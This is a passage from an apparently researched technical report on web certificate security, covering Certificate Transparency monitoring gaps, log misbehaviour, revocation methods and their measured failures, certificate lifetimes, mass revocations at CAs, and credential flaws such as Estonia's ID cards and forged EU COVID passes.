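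All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Yet the first public alarm that Cloudflare lists, a post on Hacker News, came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare then received two reports through its scheme for disclosing security flaws, but staff misjudged both. The company began to investigate on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. That same day, Zhang (2025) noted in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

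Cloudflare should have been better prepared than most companies to notice false certificates, because it operates CT logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also gets so many legitimate certificates for its many names that staff could not review all the alerts by hand. It had not built adequate filters, so it had left alerts off for some of its domains.

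Cloudflare admits that the certificates were published partly by luck. Windows trusted Fina, and most programs that send encrypted queries to 1.1.1.1 do not check for proof of logging (SCTs), so a certificate could have fooled such a program without appearing in a log. Fina's explanation seemed to treat the logging as part of the mistake. Fina said that it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign of an attack, but it would not have seen one on a user's own network.

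Unmitigated Risk points out that attackers can also search the logs for small CAs that keep making mistakes, and target one of them. Attackers could have seen Fina's errors for as long as Cloudflare could.

### How much monitors miss

Large companies can build their own monitors, but the volume of records makes this demanding. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the logs received about 15 million new records a day in 2022, up from about 6 million in 2018. Most domain owners therefore rely on third-party monitors, and CT has no mechanism for checking whether those monitors report everything.

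The researchers tested six monitors with public search pages over 52 days in early 2020. They repeatedly searched each one for the certificates of about 4,000 domains, pooled the results, and looked for certificates that only some monitors had returned. The pool held 964,050 certificates.

| Monitor | Missing from at least one search | Missing from every search |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | None |
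| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | None |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The middle column overstates the problem, because a certificate that turned up a day late counts as missing. Most of SSLMate's omissions came with an error message, so the user would at least have known the search had failed. The last column is more worrying. Entrust returned no more than 5,000 certificates per search, and Facebook lost some whenever results ran to several pages.

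Some faults would have helped an attacker. Entrust's search, for example, was case-sensitive, though browsers ignore case in domain names. An attacker who obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have used it against visitors to Facebook, and a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found it.

Logs usually added new certificates within minutes, but monitors took much longer to show them. Google and SSLMate took up to two days to show nearly all the delayed certificates, crt.sh took up to six days, Censys up to 15 days, and Entrust more than a month.

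These figures are from 2020, and the monitors' operators have since fixed some of the faults. They also describe search pages, not the email alerts that many domain owners depend on. Ayer, whose company runs the SSLMate monitor, strongly disputed an earlier experiment in which monitors missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of certificates. In a discussion started by Kimura (2023) in *Reliability of Monitors*, he wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's results and had counted certificates that no browser would accept. He said they could not show him a single valid certificate that was missing. Ayer has a commercial interest in defending SSLMate, but the later study also found nothing that it always missed.

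Sun and colleagues propose programs called watchers, which would regularly compare the results from several monitors. A domain owner can get some of the same benefit by using two monitors, since the faults the researchers found mostly differed from one monitor to another.

### Acting on an alert

Cloudflare took 18 months to notice Fina's certificates, but the response was quick once it did. Cloudflare notified Microsoft at 12:16 UTC on 3 September and heard nine hours later, at 21:27, that Microsoft was blocking them. Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

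A log keeps listing a false certificate after someone discovers it, but cannot revoke or block it. The certificate keeps working until a CA revokes it and software recognizes the revocation, or until a browser maker blocks it.

The logs make the response to a CA failure more precise. Once browsers require SCTs, investigators can list every certificate that a failed CA's key has signed and that those browsers would accept. Browser makers might then block a few certificates instead of removing the whole CA. Nobody could make such a list for DigiNotar in 2011. Since then, the logs have revealed Symantec's test certificates and helped to expose the false dates on WoSign's certificates. Google reports that the logs have also revealed problems at many other CAs, often problems the CA did not know about.

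### Logs that show different views

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing the victim one that contains the false certificate and monitors one that omits it. Both trees could pass every consistency check, because those checks compare a tree only with its own earlier versions. More simply, the operator could sign an SCT and never add the certificate to any tree. Browsers would not detect the omission because they do not request inclusion proofs.

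CT on its own can identify the CA behind a false certificate only if the logs are honest. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* found this using a program that searches a mathematical model for attacks by dishonest CAs, logs and monitors. Laurie's 2014 claim that CT introduced no new trusted third party, because anyone could catch a misbehaving log, was therefore too optimistic.

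In practice, an attacker who controls a CA would also have to obtain SCTs from two log operators, either by getting them to cooperate or by stealing their keys. Browsers accept logs from only seven or eight operators, with nearly the same list in each browser, and the attacker can choose any two operators. The need for SCTs is a real obstacle, but it depends on trusting a small group of organisations.

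Laurie's remedy was gossip, in which browsers and websites would exchange the signed tree heads they had seen and eventually expose any conflicting versions of a log. Nobody found a practical way to do this. Browsers have no standard way to communicate with each other, and developers have abandoned an attempt to pass the messages through websites. The mathematical model also shows that gossip can prove a log operator has shown two different trees but does not reveal the hidden certificate, so it can't establish whether a CA was at fault.

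Google uses SCT auditing instead. For users who have agreed to it, Chrome sends a random sample of the certificates and SCTs it encounters to a monitor that Google runs. The monitor can then check whether the logs contain those certificates. In the model, this works even if the logs are dishonest, as long as the monitor is honest and knows which certificates are genuine.

How much protection this gives depends on the size of the attack. If Chrome samples each connection with probability *p*, and an attacker uses a false certificate on *n* connections from participating users, the chance that at least one reaches the auditor is

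1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* were one in 10,000 (an invented figure). Random auditing would have a 63% chance of detecting an attack on 10,000 connections, but only about a 0.1% chance of detecting an attack on ten. It is therefore a reasonable deterrent to intercepting a whole country's traffic, as happened in Iran in 2011, but it gives a single journalist hardly any protection.

It also gives more power to Google, which already develops Chrome and runs logs and a large CA. If Google's monitor received a false certificate and did nothing, outsiders would struggle to detect this. The model's designers show that signed receipts from the monitor could make such neglect provable, but they do not offer this as a finished proposal.

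Nobody has publicly documented a log operator deliberately showing different trees to different people, but few people outside Google could detect it.

### Ordinary log failures

The known log failures were accidents or break-ins. In 2018 Scheitle and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt was sending nearly all its certificates to Google's logs and Cloudflare's Nimbus log. Nimbus had trouble handling the load and issued faulty SCTs, and people began to discuss whether browsers should stop accepting it.

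In May 2020, intruders broke into a server belonging to one of DigiCert's logs through a flaw in its management software, and DigiCert had to assume they could have taken the log's signing key. The following year, a single wrong bit in another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, meant that the stored entries no longer produced the tree root DigiCert had signed. DigiCert could not correct the error without breaking its promise never to change the log, so it stopped adding certificates to it.

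Neither failure at DigiCert caused widespread trouble for websites, because each certificate has SCTs from more than one operator. Outsiders noticed one wrong bit among millions of entries in Yeti, which also shows how sensitive the checks are.

### The cost of publishing every name

A certificate contains the full names of the servers it covers, so logging it publishes them. To find out who was reading the logs, Scheitle and colleagues created 11 server names in 2018 that were too random to guess, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates for them. Outsiders first looked up each name between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it appeared in a log. Within about two hours, most of the servers had received their first web connection. One machine, on a network known for ignoring complaints, tried 30 different ports, almost certainly looking for a way in.

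The names in the logs often show what a server does. Words such as "webmail", "admin" and "staging" are common, and some names show which product is running. The researchers used the most common words to guess more names under other domains, and found 18.8 million that existed.

Because the logs are public, companies can also use them to find phishing sites early. By searching the logs for lookalike names, the team identified more than 126,000 probable phishing domains, about half of them imitating Apple. The certificates for these domains were correctly issued, since the scammers did control the names.

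Some CAs and companies asked for a way to hide part of a domain name in the logs. Google refused, arguing that an attacker could hide a false certificate the same way. It suggests using a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly below a domain without listing them, or a private CA for internal systems. Publishing the names was acceptable because most website names are public anyway, but logging people's credentials in the same form would be much harder to justify.

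### Cheaper logs

A log earns its operator no money and has to run almost without interruption. The original standard also requires the operator to compute a proof for anyone who asks, usually from a very large database. The expense affects security too, because if few organisations can afford to run a log, the system depends on those few.

A newer design, static-ct-api, stores the tree as ordinary files. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* lists it as an extension of RFC 6962. The operator cuts the tree into tiles, each containing up to 256 neighbouring hashes from one level. A full tile never changes, so cheap storage services can hold it and any web cache can serve copies. Anyone who wants a proof downloads the necessary tiles and computes it from them. For a log of 2³⁰ certificates, this means downloading four tiles, about 27 kilobytes, instead of a 960-byte proof, but the operator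 no longer has to compute proofs.

Unlike earlier logs, these also add a certificate to the tree before returning the SCT. This usually takes no more than about a second, a delay CAs accept. An SCT from an honest log therefore confirms that the certificate is already in the tree, but a dishonest operator can still sign an SCT for a certificate it leaves out.

Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its older logs at the end of November 2025 and now relies on a newer kind of log. No browser has adopted the formal second version of the CT standard.

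### Merkle Tree Certificates

Switching to signatures that can resist quantum computers would greatly increase the data a browser receives when it opens a connection. Today it usually receives two public keys and five signatures: one on the opening exchange, one on the site's certificate, one on the intermediate certificate, and two from the logs. With a common modern method, these total about 450 bytes. ML-DSA-44, a standard post-quantum method, has signatures of 2,420 bytes and keys of 1,312 bytes, which would raise the total to 14,724 bytes on every new connection, enough to slow down many pages noticeably.

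Merkle Tree Certificates, a design by engineers at Google, Cloudflare and elsewhere, save space by building the log into issuance.

1. The CA checks applicants as usual, but keeps its own public, append-only log and adds each new certificate to it.
2. It signs the head of the tree, so that one signature covers every certificate in it. Independent organisations check that the CA has only added entries, and sign the tree head as well.
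3. Browser makers send recent tree heads to their users' browsers in background updates.
4. The website sends its public key and an inclusion proof. The browser checks the proof against a tree head that it already has.

If a tree head covers four million certificates, the proof takes 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. The browser also needs the site's key and its signature on the opening exchange. The total is 4,436 bytes, less than a third of the conventional figure.

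Today a CA can sign a certificate without logging it, and only software that requires SCTs will reject it. Merkle Tree Certificates remove this weakness as well as saving space, because a certificate without an inclusion proof is invalid everywhere. This is close to the design Laurie first wanted, and it has become practical because CAs no longer have to wait for a separate log.

The problem of different views remains, though reduced. A dishonest CA could maintain a second tree, but it would have to get the independent signers to sign that tree's head or get the head into the browser maker's updates. Users would depend even more on the browser maker. A program that receives no updates, or a browser that has been offline for a while, would need a larger certificate that includes the signatures, and its safety would depend on whether it required the independent signers' signatures. Many of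 the tools that ignore SCTs today could also fail to require these signatures.

Google and Cloudflare announced a trial in October 2025. In February 2026, Google said it had no immediate plans to accept conventional post-quantum certificates from public CAs in Chrome and aimed to open the new system to those CAs in 2027. If Google keeps to this plan, CAs that want to serve Chrome's users after the change will have to log every certificate, as they have in practice since 2018, and domain owners will still have to read the logs.

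## Measurements of revocation: whether a bad certificate can be withdrawn in time

A domain owner who finds a false certificate in the public logs can ask the CA to revoke it. Revocation is also the main remedy when someone steals the private key of a genuine certificate.

Visitors to a site without a certificate see a warning page, but once a CA has signed a certificate, software treats it as valid by default. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues call this a "default-valid" model in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. The model is safe only if somebody notices a bad certificate, the CA publishes the revocation, and the visitor's software receives it and acts on it.

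### Lists, online checks and stapling

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). Each CA publishes a signed file that lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, when it revoked them, and sometimes why. A certificate includes the address of the relevant list, so a browser can download the list and look for the serial number.

To check whether one certificate has been revoked, a browser has to download the whole revocation list. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 of these lists every day for six months. The median certificate's list was 51 KB, and the largest list, one of Apple's, was 76 MB. Most lists expired within a day, so browsers would gain little by storing copies.

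The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was meant to fix this. The browser sends the CA one certificate's serial number and gets back a short signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues) reports that the query delays the page by 100 to 300 milliseconds. The query also reveals to the CA which site the user is visiting, and others on the network can read it because it is unencrypted. Answers often remain valid for up to a week, so an attacker who has saved a "good" answer can replay it after the CA revokes the certificate.

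With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer and sends it with its certificate. This removes most of the delay and the privacy problem, but each website's operator has to switch it on. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* estimated adoption at 24% of certificates in 2014, while Liu and colleagues' estimates for March 2015 were between 3% and 7%, depending on how they counted.

An attacker with a stolen key can leave out the staple. Must-staple, a marker in the certificate, requires the browser to refuse the certificate if it arrives without a valid staple. Firefox enforced the marker but Chrome did not, and a site that used it would go offline if its server failed to fetch a fresh staple in time.

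### Soft-fail and hard-fail

Sometimes a browser requests a certificate's status and gets no reply, perhaps because the CA's server is down or a hotel's login page is blocking the request. The browser then accepts the certificate anyway if it uses soft-fail, or rejects it if it uses hard-fail.

Soft-fail gives no protection against an attacker who controls the network. To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to sit between the visitor and the real site. From there they can also block the browser's query to the CA, and the browser will accept the certificate when it gets no answer. Netcraft notes that Langley, who helped design CT, made this argument against online checks. A soft-fail check can still help against an attacker who has only redirected a domain's DNS records, as in the registry hijacks of September 2026, because redirecting those records doesn't give them control over a visitor's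 queries to the CA.

Hard-fail would stop the attacker, but every site would then depend on its CA's servers. If those servers were available 99.9% of the time and browsers stored no answers, the sites would be unreachable for nearly nine hours a year. Anyone who could overload the servers could take thousands of sites offline at once.

Liu and colleagues favour hard-fail. They argue that browsers can store revocation answers, that CAs can spread copies over many servers, and that customers would put pressure on unreliable CAs. This might work eventually, but in the meantime hard-fail would hurt websites and visitors who had done nothing wrong.

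An error at GlobalSign, a large CA, gave an idea of what this would be like in October 2016. While tidying up its roots, GlobalSign revoked a cross-certificate, and browsers treated every certificate beneath it as revoked too. They blocked Dropbox, The Guardian and many other sites, according to iTnews' *GlobalSign cert error sees browsers block top websites*. GlobalSign's servers had given a wrong answer, but under hard-fail an outage would have had much the same effect.

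### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They created their own root, installed it on each test machine, and built 244 test sites with different certificate chains. Some chains contained a revoked certificate, and some had revocation servers that did not respond. The table gives the results for a website's own certificate, leaving out Extended Validation certificates, which several browsers checked more carefully.

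| Browser | Checked whether the certificate was revoked | If no status was available |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | Only against Google's built-in list | Accepted |
| Firefox 40 | Yes, by OCSP only | Accepted |
| Safari 6 to 8, Opera 31 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused |
| Browsers on iPhone, Android and Windows Phone | No | Accepted |

No browser passed every test with its default settings. The two Android browsers requested staples but ignored them, even when a staple showed that the certificate was revoked. Phone users therefore had no protection from revoked certificates, although phones are often on public wireless networks where interception is easy.

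### Lists that browser makers deliver

By 2013 Chrome skipped the online query for most certificates, though it still made one for Extended Validation certificates. Google instead collected the CAs' revocation lists, selected some of the entries and sent them to Chrome in background updates called CRLSets. An attacker on a hotel's network cannot block a list that reached the laptop the day before.

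Google limited the file to 250 KB, so it had to leave out nearly all revocations. Liu and colleagues found 41,105 of about 11.5 million revocations in it, less than 0.4%. Even among the 1,000 most popular domains, it contained only 41 of 392 revoked certificates. When Google removed an entry before the certificate expired, the certificate typically had about six months of validity left.

Google intended CRLSets for emergencies, and Mozilla's OneCRL, introduced in 2015, was similarly narrow. It covered intermediate certificates and had eight entries when Liu and colleagues wrote. Lists like these work well for a few very dangerous certificates, and browser makers blocked eMudhra's weak intermediates within hours. But these lists did little for ordinary website owners whose keys had been stolen.

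Liu and colleagues proposed using a Bloom filter to fit far more revocations into the same space. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each revoked certificate, the filter's builder uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. A browser looks up the positions for the certificate it has received. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate is definitely not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is, though other certificates may have set the same bits. A filter with a 1% rate of false alarms needs just under 10 bits per revoked certificate, compared with about 300 bits in an ordinary CRL.

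In 2015 a browser would have had to confirm each match with the CA, because nobody had a list of existing certificates to check for false alarms in advance. The CT logs now provide one. Mozilla's CRLite combines the logs with the CAs' full revocation lists to work out whether each certificate it covers has been revoked, then compresses the results. Ferry and colleagues report that Mozilla updates the data every 12 hours and that Firefox users download an average of 300 KB a day. Because the check runs on the user's machine, it takes almost no time, reveals nothing to the CA and sends no query that an attacker could block.

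Chrome still uses CRLSets. Google can send out a new one several times a day, but it remains a selection.

### How owners responded to Heartbleed

Even a browser that checks revocation perfectly can reject only the certificates that CAs have revoked, and CAs usually wait for the owner to ask. Researchers can rarely measure how often owners fail to ask, because they don't know which keys have been stolen, but Heartbleed made a measurement possible.

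Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. A visitor could send a short test message with a false length, and the server would reply with up to 64 KB of its own memory, which might include the private key. Servers kept no record of these messages, so when the bug became public on 7 April 2014, operators of all affected servers had to assume that their keys had been stolen. They needed to update the software, get a certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

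Zhang and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the internet to track certificates for the million most popular domains. To find servers that had been vulnerable but were now repaired, they looked for a combination of features found only in certain versions of OpenSSL. In a test on servers already known to have had the bug, this method identified 98% of them.

Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 27% of the 107,712 certificates found to be at risk and revoked only 13%. They replaced a slightly higher share of Extended Validation certificates, which cost more and usually belong to larger organisations, but did not revoke a higher share.

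Owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed never revoked the old one in 60% of cases, so anyone who had stolen its key could keep using it. About a fifth of these unrevoked certificates had at least two years left before they expired. Owners reused the old key in 4.1% of the replacements, which gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

CAs' publishing schedules do not explain the delay, because 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old. Revocations fell sharply on each of the following three weekends, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act, either at the websites or at the CAs.

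Liu and colleagues found that by March 2015, CAs had revoked more than 8% of all unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before the bug, the figure was a little over 1%. Revoked certificates still made up about 0.6% of those in use on servers. Their owners had evidently asked for revocation but left the certificate on a server they had overlooked, as Apple did with one of its servers for remote staff.

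### Keys left in public

Heartbleed was an unusual emergency, and website operators might have become more careful since. Ferry and colleagues, from Google and the security company GitGuardian, have more recent evidence. GitGuardian searches for passwords and keys that programmers publish by accident, mostly on GitHub. In July 2025 the team took 945,560 private keys from GitGuardian's collection, computed the public key for each and looked for it in Google's copy of the CT logs. They found certificates for 42,690 of the keys. Most of the rest probably had nothing to do with websites.

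On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of these keys still had an unexpired certificate. Anyone could have downloaded the keys and impersonated the sites. The researchers found only 80 revocations, and the CA had recorded that the key was compromised in only three of them. More than a fifth of the exposed certificates they checked offline were no longer in use on the live site, so the owner had moved to a new certificate and left the old one valid.

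The team sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 organisations and got 54 answers. The recipients included 19 governments and a company that runs a CA. Only 36% of companies replied even when the team was almost certain it had the right address. Some owners confused private keys with certificates. The team also contacted the cybersecurity agencies of 20 countries, and two responded within a week.

The team then contacted the CAs, which agreed to revoke certificates once they had proof that the key was public. The team submitted 2,193 certificates to nine CAs. In January 2026 it looked up all 2,622 cases in CRLite.

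| Status in CRLite, January 2026 | Keys | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate expired | 1,534 | 58% |
| Certificate not covered by CRLite | 506 | 19% |
| Revoked | 484 | 18.5% |
| Still good | 84 | 3% |
| CA not included in CRLite | 14 | 0.5% |

Of the 506 that CRLite did not cover, the researchers found 78 still valid. CRLite checks expiry first, so some of the expired certificates may also have been revoked. Still, expiry dealt with many more of these keys than revocation did, even though a research team had spent months contacting owners and CAs with Google's help.

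The sample consists of keys that people carelessly published, which may not be typical of stolen keys, and the researchers did not show that anyone had misused them. But these should have been easy cases for revocation, because the evidence was public and the researchers had told many of the owners.

### Shorter lifetimes

Expiry takes effect without anyone sending or receiving a message. Most software, including the programming libraries and download tools that ignore revocation, checks a certificate's dates against the clock by default.

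The CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional in March 2024, and Let's Encrypt, which had found it expensive to run, shut down its OCSP servers in August 2025. CAs must still publish CRLs for most certificates, and browser makers build their own lists from them. In April 2025 the Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. The Forum's rules exempt such short-lived certificates from revocation because they expire about as quickly as a CA could be expected to revoke them.

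A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose that a certificate lasts *L* days, that a thief is equally likely to steal its key at any moment, and that revocation has no effect. On average the theft happens halfway through, so the key remains useful for

*L* / 2

days. In practice, many operators replace a certificate after about two-thirds of its lifetime, to leave time for things to go wrong. A thief who steals the key while it is in use then does so, on average, a third of the way through, and has two-thirds of the lifetime left.

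| Certificate lifetime | Average exposure if used until it expires | Average exposure if replaced after two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 100 days | 133 days |
| 100 days | 50 days | 67 days |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 31 days |
| 6 days | 3 days | 4 days |

Fast, reliable revocation would reduce exposure from stolen certificates more than a 47-day limit on their lifetime. If owners discovered every theft and all software refused the certificate within five days of the theft, exposure would last about five days, whatever the certificate's lifetime. But if owners revoked only 13% of stolen certificates, as they did in the three weeks after Heartbleed, average exposure for a 200-day certificate would fall only from 100 days to 87. Even that assumes each revocation took effect everywhere at the moment of the theft.

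The calculation assumes a new key each time. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement certificates in the months before Heartbleed reused the old key. Ferry and colleagues found a single leaked key used in 4,614 certificates over three years. Because a website sends its certificate to every visitor, a thief who has a reused key can get each new certificate and continue impersonating the site. Shorter lifetimes help only if the renewal software also changes the keys.

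Shorter certificate lifetimes also help less when an attacker tricks a CA into issuing a certificate than when a legitimate certificate is compromised later, because the attacker can use it for its full lifetime instead of, on average, half. DigiNotar's false Google certificate worked for about 50 days before the CA revoked it, so a 47-day limit would have ended it only about three days sooner.

Very short lifetimes, like hard-fail, make a site depend on its CA being available. A site with a six-day certificate has to get a new one every few days or go offline. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) mentions a fault in May that stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for several hours. A site that renews halfway through a six-day certificate has three days to spare, so that fault would not have taken it offline, but a week-long outage would. Most sites with 47-day certificates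 would stay online through a week-long outage.

### When the issuer's own key is lost

None of this protects against a thief who has a CA's signing key. When one false certificate expires, the thief can sign another for any name, with whatever dates browsers will accept. A six-day limit would have ended DigiNotar's Google certificate before large-scale use of it began on 4 August, but the intruders could have signed a new one every week for as long as they controlled the system.

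A CA's own certificates last for many years, and the eMudhra case showed that a block has to reach every program that relies on them. Liu and colleagues found 18 intermediate certificates, just under 1% of their sample, that contained no usable address for either a CRL or an OCSP server. A browser that relied on those methods could not have learned that any of them had been revoked.

Revoking an intermediate certificate also invalidates every legitimate certificate issued under it. Shorter lifetimes for website certificates make such a revocation a little easier, because customers who already replace their certificates automatically every few weeks can quickly move to another intermediate.

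### Why CAs revoke late

The Baseline Requirements give a CA 24 hours to revoke a website certificate whose key is compromised, and five days for many breaches of the rules. CAs have often missed these deadlines. Reasons include money, their customers' circumstances and their own systems.

In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore when checking control of some domains through DNS records. It gave affected customers 24 hours' notice of revocation, but some that ran critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting their services, according to DigiCert (2024). After talks with browser makers, it extended the period to 120 hours, as Mozilla's *DigiCert* (2024) records. The extension was probably sensible because the missing underscore posed little risk, but it also showed other customers that deadlines could move.

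GoDaddy had a much more serious problem in 2021, when an intruder in its WordPress hosting service exposed 457,911 private keys. iTnews' *GoDaddy took weeks to revoke compromised certificates* reports that the company had revoked only 17,300 certificates after three days and needed another ten days to finish. Its systems could not handle the volume, and it mistakenly revoked up to 125,000 of the replacement certificates.

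A CA can also lose customers by revoking certificates promptly, as Symantec and Entrust knew. StartCom charged $24.90 to revoke one of its free certificates, so owners had a reason not to revoke an exposed one.

Mass revocations over technical rule violations have become fairly common. *Compliance Update* (2026), a notice from SSL.com, describes one in April 2026 that followed a fault in how a supplier's software repeated domain checks from several places. SSL.com said the checks had given the right answers. In July the Greek CA HARICA had to revoke server certificates issued to universities and research bodies over nearly four months, because the certificates did not follow its published policy. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned Czech administrators that the revocation included certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier HARICA incident.

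One remedy is to automate certificate renewal. Mozilla requires CAs to rehearse a mass revocation every year. In its 2026 exercise, Let's Encrypt (2026) invented a fault, revoked certificates on a test system and planned to send customers' software a signal to renew immediately. This signal works for websites that renew automatically, but many of the customers who ask for more time still install certificates by hand.

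### GoDaddy's 403,643 certificates

In October 2026 an outsider told GoDaddy that some of its certificates did not match its published rules. GoDaddy's preliminary report appears in Mozilla's *GoDaddy*, an entry in the public incident tracker. The mismatch was in the fields that identify the policy under which GoDaddy issued a certificate and link to the policy document. There is no sign in the report that any key was exposed or that anyone obtained a certificate for somebody else's domain. GoDaddy was still investigating the cause.

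GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, changed the document to match them, and resumed issuing them. But a certificate must comply with the rules in force when the CA signed it, so correcting the document did not make the existing certificates compliant. GoDaddy counted 404,607 of them and had until 23:45 UTC on 18 October to revoke them all.

GoDaddy began contacting customers by email, text message and telephone on 14 October. In a separate report on the delay, also on Mozilla's tracker, it said it had revoked 170,566 certificates by the deadline, fewer than half of those affected. It was coordinating replacements with customers that included government, financial and health organisations. According to Antipov, it had finished by 22 October. The final count was 403,643 certificates, of which GoDaddy had revoked 378,067. The other 25,576 had already expired.

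That day some of Gibraltar's government websites showed security warnings or were inaccessible. GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that the government's IT department was still installing replacements. GoDaddy had told customers that getting a new certificate was not enough if their server kept presenting the old one. The warnings suggest that at least some visitors' browsers now act on revocation, which few would have done reliably in 2015.

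GoDaddy revoked 378,067 certificates that posed no known danger, whereas Ferry and colleagues found only 80 revocations among certificates whose keys were on public websites. The rules lead to this because a CA can search its own records for a wrong field but usually learns of a stolen key only if somebody reports it.

An exception for harmless errors would have spared Gibraltar the disruption. However, the CA would have to decide which errors were harmless while its customers pressed it for more time. In 2024, Entrust judged its missing policy links harmless and then revoked the certificates late. A better exception might let browser makers decide, as they did informally for DigiCert, provided they published their reasons.

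Gibraltar's government advised visitors not to bypass the warnings or enter personal or payment details, and to try again later. This was good advice even though the sites were safe, because visitors had no practical way to tell a certificate with a wrong policy field from one with a stolen key.

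## Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals in credentials for people, devices and software

Issuers also sign credentials for people, cameras and computer programs, and checks on these credentials can go wrong in two ways. A wrong acceptance lets through someone or something that should have been stopped, as when a program trusts a forged website certificate. A wrong refusal stops someone who should have been let through, as when visitors were cut off from two Indian government websites after the eMudhra incident.

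### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use private keys stored on their national identity card's chip to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) that an attacker with enough computing power could work out a card's private key from its public key. The flaw affected around 800,000 cards issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

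Key generation had failed, as it later did at eMudhra. The cards used RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are large secret primes, and anyone who can find *p* and *q* can sign as the card's owner. Generating large primes is hard work for a small chip, so manufacturers look for shortcuts, as the Estonian company Cybernetica explains in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. Infineon, which made the chips, used only primes of the form

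*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and the chip chose *k* and *a* at random.

As a small example of the weakness, let *M* be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. The product of two primes whose remainders are among those 12 also leaves one of the 12, so the pattern is visible in the public key. On the real cards, *M* was the product of the first 126 primes, and the pattern ruled out nearly all possible values of *p*. The researchers estimated that breaking one card's key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core. Renting many processors could cut this to days at a cost of $20,000 to $40,000, which might be worth paying to impersonate a minister but not every cardholder.

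The chip had passed an official security certification, according to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of how such certifications work in practice. An earlier memo about the flaw had not alerted Estonia because it named a company that built products around the chip rather than Infineon. RIA complained in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that both the manufacturers and the official warning systems had failed it.

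Estonia nevertheless recovered well. The chip could also use elliptic-curve keys, which did not have the flaw, and RIA and its partners wrote software that let people switch their cards to these keys at home or at a police service point. The police board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November. A month later, people had updated about 330,000 of them, and the board planned to revoke the rest on 1 April 2018. Owners could still update a suspended card, which revocation would have prevented. RIA notes that other countries with the same chips revoked the certificates. Documents signed and time-stamped before the suspension remained valid.

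Estonia's prime minister said he knew of no identity theft resulting from the flaw, IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports. This is only moderately reassuring, because a signature made with a recovered key looks exactly like the owner's. The repair also temporarily shut the owners of some 430,000 cards out of online services unless they had another credential, such as the mobile-phone version that 160,000 people used. RIA later observed that most of the nearly 5,000 services relying on the card no longer accepted a handwritten signature or a personal visit as an alternative.

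Estonia had a separate problem with keys made outside the card. The researcher Paršovs told RIA that some cards' keys had not come from their own chips, so copies might exist elsewhere. RIA did not accept this on his word alone, and confirming the fault took nearly 18 months. The final count was 74,581 cards, according to the newspaper Postimees. To save time, the manufacturer, Gemalto, had set up the police board's machines to make keys outside the cards. Nobody reported any misuse.

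### COVID certificates for Adolf Hitler

In October 2021 people began sharing a QR code that official apps accepted as proof that Adolf Hitler was fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Each country in the EU's scheme signed certificates with its own keys, and a certificate that worked in one country worked in all of them. The scheme was therefore only as safe as its weakest issuer, just as the web is only as safe as its weakest certificate authority. The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry* reports that a seller on a hacking forum was offering working codes in any name for €300.

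Educated Guesswork's blog post *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* pointed out that the bogus certificates carried signatures from several keys, mostly North Macedonia's but also French and Polish ones. The European Commission concluded that no key had leaked, though many people had assumed that someone had stolen a country's signing key. Someone with a valid login to a national system, or someone misusing such a login, had asked the system to sign, according to Vumetric's *EU key management in 2022* (2021). As with DigiNotar, control of the issuing system was enough to get bogus certificates signed without copying a key.

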